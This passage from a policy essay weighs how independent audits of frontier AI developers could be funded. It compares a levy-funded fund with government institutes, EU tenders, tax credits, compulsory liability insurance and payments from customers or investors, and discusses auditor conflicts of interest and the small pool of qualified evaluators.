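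The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which auditors can't work for a company they have audited. This might deter good candidates, so the fund might have to pay auditors while they wait. If 20 auditors left each year and each received $300,000 for a year's wait, the cost would be $6 million a year, about 3% of the $190 million budget. Many evaluators are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for someone, so the law would probably have to require the wait, instead of auditors' contracts.

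Shares need a stricter rule than past jobs, because an auditor who owns them still gains if the company does well. AEF-1 recommends that evaluators stay out of an audit if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company. A fund could extend this to shares in competitors and shares held by more distant relatives. The rule would have to exempt ordinary index funds, or almost anyone with a pension could be excluded once the developers went public. A former employee who can't yet sell their shares would have to wait, even if nobody knew the company's systems better.

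A levy would reduce but not end auditors' dependence on donors with stakes in AI. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, helps fund AI safety work and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The fund could require auditors to publish the names of their main donors and any large AI investments those donors hold. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy and stop giving.

### Too few people to choose from

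Each of these rules would exclude people from a field that has very few people to begin with. Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, and often share their social circles and views about risk. If everyone in the field worries about the same dangers, any auditor a neutral fund chose could miss the same faults.

Suppose 300 people have the necessary skills and strict rules on past jobs, shares and family ties exclude half of them. A fund that needed 120 auditors would have to recruit four out of every five who were left. In its early years, it would do better to bar people only from auditing companies they have recent ties to. It could apply complete bans only to its own managers and the allocation committee, where it needs far fewer people.

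The fund could use its training account to bring in people from other fields, such as accident investigation or computer security. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills with simulated cases hidden among their normal work, as some forensic laboratories do. Newcomers could then prove themselves without years of contacts in the industry. Training them would take time, and the fund would have to pay them before they produced any audits.

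Even with more auditors, all of them could come to depend on the fund for their survival. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no single funder should be essential to an auditor's survival. A fund that pays for every compulsory audit would go against this, but auditors' other income would mostly come from donors and developers. Contracts lasting several years, published reasons for rejecting a bid, and a right of appeal to someone outside the fund would help auditors criticise the fund's rules without risking their short-term income.

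## Could government budgets or private payers do the job instead?

Governments could pay for AI audits from their ordinary budgets instead of creating a levy. The $190 million a year estimated earlier is a tiny part of any large country's budget, and there would be no levy base for companies to dispute in court. Insurers, customers and investors might also pay, since they can lose money when AI goes wrong. But auditors would still need independence from developers and politicians, a steady income, and enough money to hire skilled staff.

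### What governments spend now

| Public body | Money | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of the British institute's | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
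| EU AI Office | EU budget, including €9.08 million for outside help with evaluations | 145, of whom 38 work in the AI safety team | Can demand information and access to models, with fines for refusal |

Britain has the best-funded testers. The government committed £240 million to its institute in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million. Even spread over three years, the new money will raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%. The government also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

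The money seems to have produced results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this is only rough evidence of the difference between the two institutions.

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million government loan to spend over two years, so its total for 2026 is less than the estimated $18 million cost of auditing one frontier developer. A bill from Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment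 for the larger sum, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that caps what such bills can authorise.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than either of them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and it can fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Within a month it had sent developers its first formal requests for information. Some covered security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

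However, the office has few people to use these powers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, says that more than 150 people are needed and that rigid pay scales slow hiring. The AI safety team also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* on the Croatian site tportal.

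Low pay is a problem in Washington too. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for short "tours of duty". This might work, but an official who expects to join an AI developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize it.

### Hiring outsiders with taxpayers' money

A government that can't recruit enough experts can pay organisations that already employ them. The EU AI Office is doing this through a €9.08 million tender in six parts, or lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover a kind of risk:

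- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- hacking;
- loss of control over AI;
- harmful manipulation;
- wider social harms.

The sixth lot pays for software and methods to test AI agents.

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors hold workshops with the office to describe how a disaster might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They also adapt public tests, build new ones that only the Commission can see, and attack models on request to find weaknesses. Keeping the new tests private makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them.

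FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group working on the weapons lot. It says the work will last three years and names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). This is SecureBio's second large government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI, according to SecureBio (2026). The consultancy Technopolis is handling the lot on social harms (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

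Under the tender, a public body chooses and pays the evaluators, and developers have no say. The tender therefore already does much of what a levy-funded administrator would do, and it shows that independence from developers doesn't require a levy. But all six lots together cost less than the estimated price of auditing one developer for a year, so the contractors can't keep a full team at every company.

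Britain tests AI models itself and also gives grants to outside researchers. Its systemic safety grants, which began in 2024, offered up to £200,000 each for work on protecting society from the effects of AI. The larger Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and offered grants of up to £1 million. These grants suit open research better than audits, because they let academics choose a question and publish the answer but don't give them a right to examine a company.

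Public programmes can also depend on AI companies. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Britain's new biosecurity initiative has £165 million of public money and will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, but the initiative could come to rely on them. A scientist there who reported that one of these companies' models made it easier to produce a virus would be criticising a donor.

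The United States has a similar problem with public computing. The National AI Research Resource gives academics free computing power, data and software. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with donations from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A bill to make the programme permanent was still in committee in January 2026, ten months after arriving there, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

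Researchers can use publicly funded computers to test open models without asking a developer for credits, but they can't run a closed model on those computers unless its developer agrees. An auditor would therefore gain less from public computing than an academic would.

Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and funding from governments and donors. She suggests paying for it by redirecting some existing technology subsidies. The timing is poor in the United States, where federal spending on scientific research is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion in the headline is for using AI in science, not for checking whether AI is safe.

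### What happened when politicians changed their minds

Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, within weeks of taking office in 2024. It revived the supercomputer less than a year later. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its budget, but the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

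CAISI has been much less stable. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name, which officials said reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

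Politicians also interfered with what CAISI told the public. According to Transformer, in May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models shortly before the government restricted them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work.)

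CAISI's yearly grant from Congress stayed at $10 million throughout. A levy might have paid for more testing, but it wouldn't have protected CAISI's director or let CAISI publish. To prevent that kind of interference, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish its findings, whether taxpayers or AI companies funded it.

A levy is better protected against neglect than an annual grant. Congress has to decide on CAISI's grant every year, so the grant can stay small because nobody makes it a priority. A permanent levy that covers the cost of required audits would grow with the amount of auditing unless politicians acted to stop it.

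Several bills would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI's duties into law and order a study of moving it to another part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would also make it easier for the government to hire AI experts. Such a law would make it harder for a president acting alone to dismantle CAISI, though a later Congress could repeal the law.

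In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026)). It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, and CAISI's role could easily change again afterwards.

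### Would licensed private testers do better?

Gillian Hadfield doesn't think a bigger CAISI would be enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she argued that the tests CAISI would need don't exist yet, and that nobody can say how much testing makes a model safe. She wants the government to license private verifiers because she expects this to draw investment and talent into the science of measuring AI. (She developed the idea with colleagues at Fathom.)

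Private verifiers can pay higher salaries than the civil service, and they are harder for politicians to control. A president can't dismiss their directors, although officials can still withdraw their licences.

It is less clear that private funding would produce the missing science, because developers would have little reason to pay for methods their competitors could also use. The EU's tender instead pays private groups directly to build new tests, so the groups don't need developers as customers.

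The government would also need its own experts to supervise the verifiers. Under the draft federal bill that Hadfield was defending, CAISI would have led the work of setting acceptable risk levels and received the verifiers' reports. With $15 million, CAISI would struggle to tell a thorough report from a careless one, so licensing private verifiers does not justify keeping it small.

### Tax credits for safety work

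Governments could instead reduce the taxes of companies that spend more on safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a 25% tax credit in ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. To qualify, a developer would have to:

- spend more on safety and security research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, apart from details that would be dangerous to release;
- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages risk.

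The credit would cover eight areas, including security, fairness, privacy and research on whether AI systems follow human values. It would expire after ten years so that Congress could review it.

Suppose a company with a 25 percent tax credit for safety spending increases that spending from $100 million to $140 million. Taxpayers contribute $35 million if the credit applies to all of the spending, and $10 million if it applies only to the increase. The first version mostly rewards work the company was already doing, while the second may tempt it to postpone spending one year so that it can claim a larger increase the next.

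A credit also helps only companies that owe tax, so loss-making developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would get nothing unless the government paid them the credit in cash or let them use it in later years.

The main weakness for auditing is that the company decides what work to do and who does it. Much of the research in these eight areas also improves products, because customers want models that follow instructions and resist hackers. A company could therefore claim the credit for work it wanted to do anyway, without letting an outsider examine anything embarrassing. Even if it spent the money on an auditor, it would still choose and pay that auditor.

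ARI's reason for proposing the credit is sound, though. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the safety of future AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later. A credit might have made the team slightly cheaper to keep, while an audit fund would not have paid for it.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Eyal and Arbel, proposes a broader system that would reward safety research, give customers credits for buying safe AI, impose rising tax penalties on companies that break the rules, and spend the penalties on public safety research. The last part resembles a levy, because companies would pay for research they don't control. But revenue from the penalties would fall as companies obeyed the rules, even though the need for research would remain. Deciding which products were safe enough for the customer credit would also require independent testing.

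### Insurers with their own money at stake

Insurers have a better reason than most payers to want an accurate audit. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, builds on this incentive in a 2026 essay first published by AI Frontiers. It proposes replacing verifiers that developers hire with compulsory liability insurance, which pays people the insured company has harmed.

The law would require each frontier developer to have an insurance policy before it could operate. An insurer would examine the developer, or hire an auditor to do so, before agreeing to cover it. A risky developer would pay more, or would have to fix its safeguards first. If the insurer was too lenient and the developer caused harm, the insurer would have to pay the victims out of its own capital.

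Unlike an ordinary auditor, the insurer would lose money whenever the developer had to pay for harm that the policy covered, even if nobody proved that the inspection was careless.

Insurers might fund research too. A separate article from LawAI, the same institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no reason to pay for their share of the benefit, while a company that insures most of the neighbourhood does. American car insurers already pay for crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes the results, and car makers have redesigned cars to get better scores.

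Car crashes are common enough for insurers to learn which cars protect people best. Catastrophes caused by AI would be much harder to price. Suppose one insurer thinks a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the first insurer were right and 90% if the second were. Ten such years would therefore do little to show which was right, but the first insurer would probably have won most of the business by charging less.

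An insurer can collect premiums for years while being too lenient, and the managers who approved the policies may have left before a claim arrives. Since the developer would choose its insurer, it would have an incentive to pick one that underestimates its risk.

Policy limits create another problem. Assume, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. An $18 million audit that halved the chance would save society $50 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it.

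If the policy covered $50 billion, the insurer would save $25 million and the audit would be worth buying. But very few insurers, if any, could risk that much on one client. The United States has dealt with this in nuclear power by requiring about $500 million of private insurance for each large plant. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which still might not cover the worst accident.

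AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The developer would pay investors regular interest, while a separate company held their money in safe assets. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, that money would cover losses. This would remove the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt before it pays, and regulators could make the bonds compulsory. Investors would still have to estimate the risk, and lawyers would have to define an AI catastrophe before one had happened.

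Insurers, however, are currently trying to reduce their exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the industry saw AI as too much of a "black box". Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI rather than frontier developers, whose risks are probably even harder to judge.

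CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use, how they manage them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a reliable way to check clients' defences. If compulsory AI insurance took as long, developers would spend most of that time with policies that insurers didn't know how to price.

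A law could require insurance sooner, but if nobody offered a policy, developers might have to stop operating. Legislators would then be under pressure to lower the minimum cover or have the government insure developers. If taxpayers paid for the largest losses, private insurers would again have little reason to prevent them.

### Sharing the bill among developers

Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophic failures, which would give each a reason to watch its competitors. The companies might then set up a jointly owned insurer, as many large American law firms have done. The German boiler association worked in a similar way.

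Developers understand each other's technology much better than an ordinary insurer does. But they might all use the same unsafe method, and none of them would want a jointly owned insurer to reject it. They could also use safety inspections to delay a competitor or learn its secrets.

Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that combines insurance with a levy. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run, and the money would also support risk modelling and safety research by independent experts. The fee would depend on "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods, so a developer couldn't avoid the fee just by training more efficiently.

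Government insurance would fund experts before a disaster happened, whereas ordinary insurers might wait until they had enough business to justify the expense. But officials would find it just as hard to set the right price, and the government, unlike a private insurer, wouldn't go out of business if it charged too little. The independent experts would therefore matter more than any profit motive.

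### Customers and investors

Businesses that use AI might pay for audits because a bad model could cost them money. Suppose an $18 million audit would be worth $1 million to each of 100 large customers. It would be worth $100 million to them together, but no single customer would pay $18 million for it. Each would rather wait for the others to pay and then read the report, which economists call free-riding.

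An auditor could keep the report secret from everyone who hasn't paid, but this would defeat much of the purpose of a safety audit. It is also hard to stop people from sharing a report, which is one explanation for why credit rating agencies stopped relying on investors' fees. Customers could form an association and split the cost, but any company that stayed out would avoid paying its share.

Large buyers can create demand for audits by refusing to use unaudited models, but the developer then pays for the audit and chooses the auditor. A bank might insist on tests of whether a model gives accurate financial advice. It has less reason to insist on tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because most of the victims wouldn't be its customers.

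Investors have more reason to worry about an enormous lawsuit, but they also profit when a developer releases a model early. A shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares, however much damage the company does. An investor who paid for an audit might therefore respond to a bad result by selling the shares instead of warning the public.

### What could work alongside a levy

| Payer | Independence from developers | Independence from politicians | Steady income | Enough money and skill |
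|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong on pay, weaker on access | Weak, unless the law protects it | Depends on yearly budgets | Britain has a good start; low pay is a problem in Washington and Brussels |
| Public contracts and grants | Strong, if companies don't supply the computing power | Moderate | Lasts as long as the contract | Good access to outside experts, but small sums so far |
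| Tax credit | Weak | Moderate | Until the credit expires | Large developers have both, but choose the work |
| Insurer | Fairly strong, up to the policy limit | Fairly strong | Lasts while insurers offer cover | Capital is limited and expertise is scarce |
| Customers or investors | Moderate | Strong | Unreliable | Usually too little for a full audit |

Government testing combines easily with a levy. Some tests involve weapons secrets that only officials and people with security clearance can handle, so taxpayers could pay for those tests while the levy paid outside auditors to examine the rest. Taxpayers could also pay for training and new tests before the first levy money arrived. The law would need to stop the legislature from cutting CAISI's budget once companies started paying. The American law on drug fees prevents similar cuts by setting a minimum for public funding.

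Insurance would also work well alongside a levy, because levy-funded audits would give insurers the information they now lack. An insurer could read the full report in confidence before setting a price, and a developer that ignored a serious finding might have to pay more for cover. This would give the developer a financial reason to fix the fault, which a levy alone doesn't provide. Insurers shouldn't choose the auditor, since they care mainly about losses they might have to pay for. The fund's auditor would also look at damage above the policy limit and harm that no court would make the developer pay for.

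A tax credit could support company research that the levy doesn't fund. But the law should exclude levy payments from the credit, or taxpayers could cover a quarter of the cost of the audits. Customers could also buy extra tests for their own uses of a model. The fund's auditors could run these tests if the customer paid and the developer had no part in choosing the auditor.
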